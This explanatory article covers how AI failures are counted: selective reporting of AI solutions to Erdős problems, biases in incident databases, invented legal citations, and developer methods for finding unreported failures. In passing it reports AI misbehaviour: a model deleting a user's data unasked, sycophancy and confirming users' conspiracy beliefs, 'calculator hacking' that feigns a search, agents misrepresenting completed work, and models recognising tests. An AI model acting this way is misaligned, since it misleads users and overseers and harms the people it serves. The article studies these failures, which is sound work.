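In mathematics, AI successes get more publicity than failures. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left behind more than a thousand problems, some famous and others almost forgotten. The mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website in 2023. By late 2025 the site had become a popular place to test AI models, partly because many of the problems come from areas of mathematics that suit language models.

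Some early announcements were wrong. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to Erdős problems, and deleted the post after a backlash, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published. This was useful, since nobody had connected those papers with the open problems, but GPT-5 had not solved the problems itself.

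Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes a similar mistake by two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price. They had been giving batches of problems to GPT-5.2, and at Christmas Barreto announced what they believed was the first Erdős problem solved entirely by a language model. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977. By 4 January they had a solution to a different problem, number 728, and nobody could find an earlier solution.

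More AI solutions to open problems followed within weeks. On 17 January the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warned on Mastodon that such news gave a skewed picture. People who try an AI tool on an open problem and get nowhere have little reason to say so, and reports of failure are less likely to go viral than reports of success. Tao recommended a new database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven recorded both successes and failures. It showed a success rate of only one or two percent on the Erdős problems.

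Tao did not dismiss the successes, since a rate of 1% to 2% across more than 600 open problems would produce about six to twelve solutions. But the solved problems were mostly among the easier ones, and the typical Erdős problem was not yet within reach. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* describes another selection effect that Tao noticed. An AI system can work through hundreds of obscure problems that no expert has time for, some of which have straightforward solutions. The problems AI solved alone were therefore probably simpler than the ones people and AI solved together.

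### Google DeepMind's 700 attempts

Google DeepMind published its failures along with its successes. In December 2025 a team it led ran an AI system on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) reported the figures for each stage in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, and emphasized them on Tao's advice.

| Stage | Number | Share of all 700 |
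|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Candidate solutions that passed an AI check | 212 | 30% |
| Candidates that human experts graded | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Correct in a meaningful sense | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new, and found by the AI alone | 5 | 0.7% |

The experts found fundamental flaws in 137 of the 200 candidates. Another 50 were technically correct but did not answer the question Erdős intended. Of the 13 that did, eight matched solutions already in the literature.

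A company that wanted good publicity could truthfully have announced that experts judged 32% of the graded solutions correct, while a critic could truthfully have said that the system found something new in 0.7% of its attempts in the same run. Readers can choose the figure that suits their question only because Feng and colleagues published all of them.

The figure of 13 could be too low, because nobody graded the answers that the AI check rejected, and some of those may have been correct. The number of new solutions fell to five when a revision in February moved one problem to the list of rediscoveries, and later accounts in Quanta Magazine and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) give four. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

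A second DeepMind team avoided much of the grading by having its agent write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), the agent resolved nine of 353 Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars per problem. If that means about $300 for every problem attempted, each success cost nearly $12,000.

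Lean can't check whether a formal statement captures the original question. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) later reviewed the nine results. The nine statements came from seven problems, and some were parts or variants of those problems. The agent had unambiguously resolved four of the seven.

### How far AI mathematics has moved since

The success rates from early 2026 are now out of date. On 20 May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous 1946 problem about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

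Reports of successes still often left out the number of attempts. In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten more problems and said it had spent less than $2,000 on each. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If it had tried 20 problems in all, the cost per solution would have been up to $4,000, and if it had tried 200, up to $40,000. Tao made the same complaint in a lecture that summer, quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom: "Successes are announced and failures are not."

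Adamczewski and Bloom responded with a fixed test. Bloom chose 68 of the hardest and most interesting conjectures still open in August. Each of five models got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. The test required complete Lean proofs, so a model that found the right argument but could not formalise it got no credit.

On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems and published the number of attempts alongside them (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts that number at about 4,000, which gives a success rate of roughly 9%. About 63% of the 372 results were complete solutions, so the model fully solved around 6% of the problems it tried. Most of the other results were special cases.

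These rates can't be compared directly with January's 1% to 2%, because OpenAI's 4,000 problems came from across mathematics and many were much harder than the typical Erdős problem. Some of the results would have been among the year's most important by any standard, including a major advance towards the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. djbinder reports that an internal Claude model, working with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, then helped prove the hypothesis itself on 20 November.

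Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures in Bloom's selection (25%) had been solved by 29 October, up from zero in August, many of them through OpenAI's release. A problem counts as solved if anyone solved it by any method, after any number of attempts, so the 25% isn't the success rate of any one model. But Bloom picked the problems in advance for their difficulty, so the increase can't be the result of someone choosing easy ones afterwards.

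AI's successes have also changed which problems people attempt. The mathematician Noga Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying because there was no point once AI could solve them. Meanwhile, AI companies began to treat Bloom's website as a benchmark. If human experts leave these problems alone while companies run model after model on them, AI's share of the new solutions will rise even if the models don't improve further.

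A proof is no less valid when the model's failures go unreported, and a mathematician can use the theorem however many other problems the model failed to solve. The failures matter to someone deciding whether to pay for another attempt or whether to trust an answer that no computer has checked. In DeepMind's run, experts graded about 15 candidate solutions for each one that was correct in a meaningful sense.

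## What incident databases contain and what they leave out

An AI failure that harms somebody and reaches the news may also enter a public incident database. Researchers rely heavily on these databases, partly because the reports that new laws require from companies mostly go to regulators and stay private. The databases hold thousands of real cases, but their contents depend as much on journalists, volunteers and sorting software as on what AI systems do.

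### How an entry gets in

Two of the best-known collections, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), accept submissions from anyone and review them. Submissions to the AI Incident Database are usually news articles. Human editors decide whether each one describes an alleged harm or near-harm involving AI, and they group articles about the same event into one incident. AIAAIC has a wider scope. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) points to its entry on Adobe training an image generator on competitors' images, which may not count as an incident under other definitions.

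The third collection belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and relies on software instead of volunteers. A news monitoring service supplies groups of articles about AI events. Language models then sort each group as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to an incident) or unrelated news.

| Collection | Source of entries | Who accepts them | Size |
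|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submissions from anyone, mostly news articles | Human editors | 1,460 incidents (mid-2026) |
| AIAAIC | Submissions from anyone | Human reviewers | 905 incidents and controversies (May 2024) |
| OECD monitor | News monitoring service | Language models | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (mid-2026) |

The OECD monitor is much larger partly because it sometimes records one event several times. It processes news in four-day windows, so an article that appears a week after the first reports may become a new incident. It also includes general articles about a trend. For example, the OECD's *Generative AI Hallucinations Undermine Legal Proceedings* (2024) is an entry whose AI-written summary covers invented citations in several court cases and warnings about political deepfakes.

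*Whose Risks Count?* screened and merged the three collections and counted 9,001 separate incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872 of them, and the OECD monitor supplied the other 6,129.

Anyone can submit to the AI Incident Database, but few people do. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it had received 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, and 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them. Most of these contributors submit articles they happen to read, and some also run keyword searches. Two years earlier, Agarwal and Nene found that four people had submitted about half of the incidents.

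A few people's habits can therefore shape what the database contains. It had seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound, and Richards and colleagues suspect this focus may come from a small team of editors who submitted many of the reports. One prolific contributor told them about giving up the search for articles on an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or time ran out, so the number of articles attached to an incident is a poor measure of how much attention it received.

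### Six filters between a harm and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter a public database. They give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people who live in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. This harm has little chance of reaching a database. The table shows how each filter applies to it.

| Filter | What has to happen | How the credit-scoring case could fail |
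|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and somebody can detect it | Each applicant sees one refusal, not the pattern |
| Attribution | Somebody recognises it as an AI failure | Applicants blame their own finances |
| Recording | Somebody creates a record, and it survives | The lender replaces the model and deletes the old scores |
| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it | The lender has no reason to publish it |
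| Capture | The database picks up the report | Only a local newspaper covers it |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | Editors see a general pattern, not a distinct incident |

The first two filters correspond roughly to noticing a failure (d in the earlier formula), the next two to telling somebody (s), and the last two to recording it (c).

The researchers argue that biases multiply across these stages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shocking chatbot reply has an 80% chance of passing each of the six stages and the credit-scoring harm has a 40% chance. The chatbot reply then has a 26% chance of passing all six (0.8⁶), and the credit-scoring harm has a 0.4% chance (0.4⁶). A twofold disadvantage at each stage becomes a 64-fold disadvantage overall, even though no single stage looks extremely biased.

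Biases compound like this only if the same harms are at a disadvantage at every stage. A harm that is hard to attribute to AI may still have a good chance of passing later stages if the victim sues, because a lawsuit creates documents and attracts reporters. Nobody has measured how many harms pass each stage, so the model shows how distortions can become large but cannot be used to estimate their size.

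Mengesha and colleagues think harms are most likely to reach incident databases when they are sudden and dramatic, clearly involve AI, and affect articulate, English-speaking people with resources. Their examples are an American chatbot whose shocking output goes viral and prompts a company statement, and a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates. They give a moderate chance to harms that are documented but later meet resistance, such as discrimination that victims challenge in court, problems that appear in academic surveys instead of the news, and terrorism cases that governments keep quiet.

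The tenant's misread lease would probably fail at the fourth filter, and the shopkeeper's missing receipts at the first.

### What studies have learned from the data

Researchers who use these databases usually acknowledge the gaps. Richards and colleagues note that published incidents tend to be surprising or controversial, that volunteers submit only a very small fraction of what the media report, and that almost all the articles are in English. In May 2024, American and British outlets supplied the most articles to the AI Incident Database, led by the Guardian with 143, and the United States accounted for 47% of AIAAIC's incidents. The databases draw on many of the same news sources, so a harm that journalists ignore is likely to be missing from all of them. Shared sources also make it harder to use the overlap between databases to estimate how many incidents are missing.

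The effect of these gaps depends on the research question. Richards and colleagues studied who responds after an AI harm, and found that accountability did not increase when the responsible company was easy to identify. Incidents in which one organisation both developed and used the system made up 45% of the total but only 33% of those with a recorded response. Incidents with no known developer or user, mostly deepfakes, made up 9% of the total but 29% of those with a response. Most of the responses to this second group came from parents, lawmakers and others demanding action, because the database's editors had wrongly labelled many reactions as company responses.

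Only 48 of the 962 incidents had any recorded response, so these percentages are based on few cases. Selection could also explain some of the pattern. An anonymous deepfake that causes no outcry is unlikely to make the news, whereas a Tesla crash may make the news whether or not anyone protests. The deepfakes in the database would then be the ones that had already provoked a reaction.

The October 2026 study *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* examined 1,331 incidents involving children, 86% of them from the OECD monitor. In 59% of cases, the researchers attributed the harm mainly to how organisations had deployed or governed the system, such as by putting a chatbot that discussed adult topics in an app popular with teenagers. They attributed 22% to misuse and 15% to technical failures of the model. They conclude that testing models alone can't prevent most of the documented harms.

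This conclusion is reasonable, but the percentages may partly reflect what reporters can see. A journalist can easily establish that an app had no effective age check, but usually needs the developer's help to find a fault inside a model. The two annotators also agreed only moderately on the main cause, and the researchers treat these results as provisional. The preference for sudden events is clearer in the types of harm. The study found 316 cases of sexualised depictions but none of desensitisation, which develops gradually and so gives reporters no single event to cover.

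The November 2026 study *Whose Risks Count?* compared AI incidents with the filings in which companies must tell US investors about important risks. Of 1,901 incidents with filings both before and after them, half involved a type of risk that the company disclosed in neither filing. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false information, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. In their filings, companies reported fewer than 2% of the specific incidents, so the filings do little to fill the gaps in news coverage.

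The overall figure of half depends on which incidents the databases contain. If journalists covered more disinformation and fewer car crashes, the share of undisclosed risks would rise without any change in the filings. The contrast between 67% and 2% depends less on that mix, and a large gap remained among the 13 companies that had incidents of both kinds. A comparison within a database can be informative even when its totals are not, if selection affects both groups similarly.

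### Why a rising count does not show rising danger

As in the formula for recorded failures, a yearly count depends on the amount of use, the rate of harm and the chance that a harm is recorded, so different changes can produce the same trend. The number of records doubles in both of these invented examples.

| | Uses | Harms per use | Chance of a record | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
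| Safer systems, more attention | × 3 | × 1/2 | × 4/3 | × 2 |
| More dangerous systems, less attention | × 3 | × 2 | × 1/3 | × 2 |

Public attention can make an AI failure more likely to be recorded, while growing familiarity with such failures can make it less likely. The insurance proposal *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes these opposing effects. A chatbot that invented a refund policy was international news in early 2024, but today even a local paper might not report the same mistake.

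The proposal also compares incidents with use, which it measures by companies' spending on access to the leading models. Between 2023 and 2025, that spending grew 25-fold while incidents involving generative AI in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled, so incidents per dollar fell by 91%. Growing under-reporting could explain the whole decline only if an incident in 2025 was less than a tenth as likely to enter the database as one in 2023. Some real improvement is therefore plausible, but spending is a weak measure of exposure because it mostly leaves out use by consumers, who are involved in many recorded incidents.

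A broader comparison combined four measures of incidents, including lawsuits and accounts that companies banned, with five measures of use. Incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%, and the decline persisted in 44 of 45 versions of the calculation that left out one or two measures. The proposal still presents this as a sign of the direction of change, not as an incident rate, because the data cover only three years and the incident measures record very different things.

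Even the number of entries can be misleading. For their study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues also searched the OECD monitor and found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Counts can also be too low, since one entry in the AI Incident Database may cover thousands of harmful conversations. The study found twelve entries for 2025 in that database, but three of them described safety tests in which researchers had prompted the harmful replies themselves.

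### Invented citations in court

Courts are unusual in that people there are paid to look for AI failures. Lawyers and people representing themselves sometimes file documents that cite court decisions invented by AI, a type of error called hallucination. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin began collecting these cases in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had found 2,334 by late November 2026. His collection covers only this type of failure, yet it has more entries than the whole AI Incident Database had in mid-2026. A separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

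Court cases make these failures easy to notice. The opposing lawyer has a paying client and a strong reason to read every citation, because exposing an invented one damages the other side's argument and credibility and can also bring in money. In a case covered by Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*, a federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay the other side up to $10,000 in legal costs and barred the lawyer from representing the plaintiffs. Judges also have their own reason to look up the cited cases, since a ruling based on an invented one would be embarrassing. Checking takes minutes, and if the case does not exist, there is little to argue about.

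Courts also make these failures easier to record. A judge who finds an invented citation may describe it in a written decision, which anyone can find and send to Charlotin. He also runs targeted searches and uses software to extract details from decisions. His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are relatively accessible.

Subtler errors still escape detection. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the defendants reported invented quotations and legal claims in the plaintiffs' brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using an AI tool without checking the citations and filed a correction the next day, which removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The defendants caught this too, but only because they read the correction closely. A search for nonexistent cases would have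 missed it, because the brief misstated what real cases had held.

Opponents have even less reason to point out an argument that subtly hurts the client who makes it. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) mentions this kind of AI mistake. Other errors never appear in a decision because the parties settle, the judge ignores the citation without comment, or both sides lack a lawyer. Most of the known cases involve people representing themselves. Charlotin says that *AI Hallucination Cases* tracks decisions, not the larger number of fake citations in all court filings.

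His count rose from 149 to 690 between June and December 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The article argues that better detection is unlikely to explain the increase, because it would also have uncovered many older cases. But judges who have learned to look for invented citations seldom reread closed cases, so better detection could still explain part of the rise.

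The numbers then fell in 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in nearly eight weeks of the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. It will probably look smaller as he finds more cases from recent quarters. The database now has 944 cases from before 2026, but it had only 690 in mid-December 2025. Even at the pace of early 2026, the last two weeks of December would have added only about 75, so he apparently found about 180 of the older cases later. Even if citations to invented cases are becoming rarer, subtler errors like those in Delaware could be increasing.

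Science has no equivalent of the opposing lawyer. A false reference in a paper seldom harms a rival, and nobody is paid to look for it. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 invented ones. Moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of them. Yin counts references and Charlotin counts court cases, so their totals don't show which profession makes more mistakes.

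Charlotin thinks there aren't that many court cases, all things considered. He may well be right, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many filings were written with AI, which nobody records.

### What the databases are good for

One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of harm can happen, even if the total number of uses is unknown. Incident databases make such cases easy to find, including ones that developers did not anticipate in their tests.

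Incident databases can help explain how a harm came about. In 2025, a weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Image recognition software often makes mistakes of this kind. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* traces the severity of this one to a procedure that sent armed police without first requiring a person to confirm the alarm. Other schools can use that lesson without knowing how often such detectors fail.

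How much readers can learn from an entry depends on its sources. Richards and colleagues cite a study that identified 24 sources of risk in the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car, from the technology to the company's culture. That study could draw on public reports by accident investigators, but most entries rely only on news articles, which rarely contain enough technical detail for a developer to avoid repeating the mistake. The database's editors have invited companies to add their own accounts, but few have.

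With duplicates and false reports removed, the number of recorded cases is also a minimum for how often a harm has occurred. Finding no cases is much weaker evidence that the harm is rare, because a failure like the credit-scoring one could affect thousands of people without producing an entry.

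## Measuring failures without waiting for reports

Developers can look for failures that nobody reported, because they store many of the conversations in which those failures happened. They can also test systems on tasks with known answers, or use recorded failures to estimate how many are missing.

### Searching for conversations that upset users

One way to search usage logs is to look for users whose mood gets worse. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with ChatGPT conversations, without having to specify in advance which kinds of failure to look for. Model judges first pick out conversations in which the user becomes more upset or discouraged. They then assess whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might explain the change, quote their evidence and rate the problem from 0 (none) to 7. Finally, they group similar problems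 so that researchers can see patterns.

In one case, a user asked ChatGPT for a macro, a small program that runs inside a spreadsheet, to delete selected data under certain conditions. It was unclear whether the user wanted to delete whole rows or only the cells in certain columns. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking first or providing a backup. The user ran it and wrote back, surprised and annoyed, that it had deleted all their data.

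A reviewer who saw only the request and the code could easily have approved the code, because it fitted one reading of the request. The user's reply revealed the failure, and the judge could work out from it that ChatGPT had guessed when it should have asked. The user did not have to press a feedback button or write to the company. But if they had restored an old copy of the file without replying, the search would probably have missed the case.

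Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Searching these conversations is a good way to find violations, but it could still miss most of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mood worsens in 5,000 of 100,000 conversations, and that 4% of those contain a violation, compared with 2% of the rest. The 5,000 conversations then contain 200 violations and the other 95,000 contain 1,900, so searching only the 5,000 would miss about 90% of the violations.

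The search also covers only users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data for improving its models. People who discuss confidential work may be more likely to refuse. Sheahan reports that the judges found some problems that users did not seem to notice, but the search picks out only users who became unhappy about something.

More capable judges did better on a test set that human experts had labelled. GPT-5 found more of the real problems, with fewer false alarms, than OpenAI's older o3 and o1 models. However, problems were more common in the test set than in real logs, where most conversations are fine. On real logs, the same judge would raise more false alarms for each real problem it found.

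### Failures that please users

Some failures make users happier, at least at first. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues from Anthropic and two academic groups studied 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs or values, or lead users to act against their values. About one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort beliefs. In some of these, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' claims that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them.

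The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs as a result. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, often because these users expressed regret. For example, some regretted sending a partner a message that Claude had written.

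A search for worsening mood might find the regretted message but would probably miss the false belief. Sharma and colleagues say their counts of actual harm are probably a lower bound, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

Flattery is another failure that users have little reason to complain about. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic could find these cases without waiting for users to report them because it started with a random sample of a million conversations.

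### Random samples and expert checks

In a random sample, every stored conversation has the same chance of selection, whether the user complained, gave praise or said nothing. If experts read 1,000 sampled conversations and find failures in 40, the estimated failure rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 5.4%. The estimate doesn't depend on anyone outside the review noticing or reporting a failure. It still covers only the tasks that users chose to bring to the system.

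Expert time is the main practical limit. Reviewing 1,000 conversations at 20 minutes each takes more than 330 hours, and some conversations would need much longer. To reduce the time needed, a model judge can label every conversation, and experts can then check random samples of both the conversations it flagged and those it passed.

Suppose the judge flags 5% of 100,000 conversations. Experts check some of these and find that 60% contain real failures. They also check 500 of the conversations that the judge passed and find five failures, or 1%. The estimated failure rate is then

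5% × 60% + 95% × 1% = 3.95%

Almost a quarter of the estimated failures are in conversations that the judge passed. If the experts had checked only the flagged conversations, they would have put the rate at 3%. The correction is rough because five failures in 500 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.3% and 2.3%. That uncertainty alone gives a range of about 3.3% to 5.2% for the overall failure rate.

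Experts can't make such checks without reading private conversations. Anthropic avoids this with its tool Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. Claude answers a set of questions about each conversation, and researchers see only totals and descriptions of groups of conversations. In the study of personal guidance, staff checked a small number of Claude's labels by hand, using conversations that users had submitted as feedback and allowed the company to review. The check therefore covered only the small minority of users who send feedback, and Claude's labels may be more or less accurate for everyone else.

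In spring 2026, Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies with this tool, each using about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's data, and some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's data.

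A judge can also report failures because the question requires it to. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to criticise every conversation, it will find a fault in each one, however trivial. For example, it may describe ordinary agreement as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic recommends letting the judge answer that there is nothing notable, and advises against using the size of a group to measure how common a problem is.

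These precautions seem to protect users. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from the results and failed. But the studies left out Anthropic's business customers on its Team and Enterprise plans and its API, so they provide little evidence about failures in much of Claude's commercial use.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Before releasing a new model, developers can also use old conversations to estimate how often it will fail. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method. OpenAI takes a random sample of ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. A model judge then checks the replies for 20 kinds of failure. After the release, the same judge checks real conversations with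 the new model, which shows how accurate the forecasts were.

Across three releases, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When the rate of a failure involving forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's standard tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, did so 54% of the time.

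For GPT-5.4, however, the researchers' method scored no better overall than assuming that every failure would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. It gave better forecasts for only 11 of the 20 kinds of failure. But it was better for eight of the 11 failures whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which is where better forecasts matter most.

Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the live product, some of which they have since fixed. Few users would have noticed this failure, so an estimate based on complaints would probably have been even worse.

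The sample excluded temporary chats, business accounts, the API, OpenAI's coding agent and any conversation with an attached file. It could have included the tenant who pasted a lease into a chatbot, but not the shopkeeper who gave an agent a folder of receipts.

Outside researchers can try the same method on public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with five OpenAI models. On average, the estimated failure rates were within about a factor of three of the real ones. But for the six kinds of failure most closely tied to agents, such as misrepresenting completed work or lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. These are the failures that heavy users of agents complain about most, and public data is least useful for measuring them.

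### Assigning the tasks

Fixed tasks, such as those in METR's benchmark, also remove users' choice of what to attempt. Testers already know what a correct result looks like, so they don't depend on anyone noticing a failure. They can include tasks that users have given up on, and they don't need access to private conversations.

The main drawback is a lack of realism. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from a test or from real use. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the records from standard tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. It labelled replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones. A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily behave differently in it, but a good result is less reassuring if the model could tell it was being tested.

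Researchers can assign tasks to people as well. To measure noticing, for example, they could give 100 bookkeepers the same 400 receipts and a spreadsheet in which an agent had made 20 known errors. If the bookkeepers found eight on average, the noticing rate would be 40%. The rate might be lower in a real shop, because people in a study may suspect there are errors to find, or higher, because shopkeepers have their own money at stake.

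| Method | Steps that no longer filter failures | Remaining distortions | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for worsening mood | Telling, recording | Users' choice of tasks, failures that upset nobody | Model judges process private conversations |
| Random sample with expert checks | Noticing, telling, recording | Users' choice of tasks, missing groups of users | Experts read private conversations |
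| Fixed tasks given to an AI system | Users' choice of tasks, noticing, telling, recording | Testers' choice of tasks, models that recognise tests | No user data needed |

### Estimating the total from overlapping lists

Researchers without access to logs can sometimes estimate how many failures are missing from the public record by comparing two incident databases. The smaller the overlap between them, the more failures are probably missing from both.

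Suppose one database lists 200 incidents, another lists 150, and 30 appear in both. The second database has found 30 of the first one's 200 incidents, or 15%. If it has also found 15% of all incidents, then its 150 entries are 15% of the total, which must be

200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

The two databases together contain 320 different incidents, so they have missed an estimated 680. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

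The method assumes that an incident's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. Incident databases break this assumption because they rely on many of the same news sources. Suppose there are 5,000 incidents, only 1,000 of them newsworthy, and both databases draw only on the newsworthy ones. The calculation gives 1,000, which is the correct number of newsworthy incidents but excludes the other 4,000.

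The estimate can be far too low even if the other incidents have a small chance of being recorded. Suppose each of the 4,000 has a 1% chance of entering each database, independently. Each database then gains about 40 entries, but the expected overlap grows by only 0.4. The new estimate is 240 × 190 / 30.4 = 1,500, still less than a third of the true number.

Poor matching causes the opposite error. If researchers fail to recognise 10 of the 30 shared incidents because the databases describe them differently, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,500. Lists from very different sources, such as user complaints and a random audit of logs, would give a better estimate than two collections of news stories, but usually only the developer has both.

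### Estimating how many reports will be of a new kind

A related method estimates how often future reports will describe a kind of failure nobody has reported before. Suppose a company sorts 200 reports by kind, and 12 of them are the only ones of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate is that about 12/200, or 6%, of further reports will be of new kinds.

To see why, imagine setting aside one of the 200 reports at random and treating it as the next to arrive. There is a 6% chance that none of the other 199 is of the same kind. The company can use this figure to decide whether to keep collecting reports. If only one of the 200 were unique, reading more reports like these would probably teach it little.

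The estimate applies only to reports that arrive in the same way as the first 200. A kind of failure that users never notice will not appear in any report, so even an estimate of 0% would not show that the company knows about every kind. The estimate also depends on how finely someone sorts the reports. If "invented a court case" and "invented a medical study" count as one kind, fewer reports will be unique.

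### Weighting reports by their chance of arriving

If researchers know how likely each kind of failure is to reach them, they can correct for the difference. A failure with a one in 100 chance of being recorded stands for about 100 failures, so it gets a weight of 100. The earlier invented example had nine records of absurd chatbot answers, each with a 0.9% chance of being recorded, and one of a plausible error, with a 0.01% chance. Weighting gives

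9 / 0.009 = 1,000 absurd answers

1 / 0.0001 = 10,000 plausible errors

Both match the true numbers, but the second estimate is based on a single record. If failures are recorded independently of each other, there is about a 37% chance that no plausible errors are recorded. The estimate would then be zero, and if two were recorded it would be 20,000.

Weighting reports can't account for failures that have no chance of being recorded, such as errors users can't detect, because there are no reports to weight. For AI failures that do get reported, weighting requires knowing how likely they were to be reported, and nobody has good measurements of that.

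The method works much better when researchers create the selection themselves. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, wanted to know how often models that normally refuse harmful requests would answer them. They altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then gave each such answer a weight of

p(x) / q(x)

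where p(x) is the probability that the original model would give answer x, and q(x) is the probability that the altered model would. If an answer is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model, it counts as one thousandth of an answer. Averaging these weights over all the answers sampled, with harmless ones counted as zero, gives the original model's rate of harmful answers.

This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the original model. It worked because the researchers could calculate both probabilities exactly and ensure that the altered model could give every answer the original might. They couldn't do this for a closed model without access to its internal workings.

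They also found that checking only one answer per request can miss most failures. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took its most likely answer to each. When they made each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The wording of a request also affected the risk. The most effective of 25 ordinary rewordings of one request raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from another model, Phi-4, from about one in a million to 19%.

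### Forecasting failures too rare for a test

As the rule of three implies, a developer with 1,000 test questions can't directly measure a failure that happens once in 100,000. But the questions on which the model came closest to failing can help predict failures at a larger scale.

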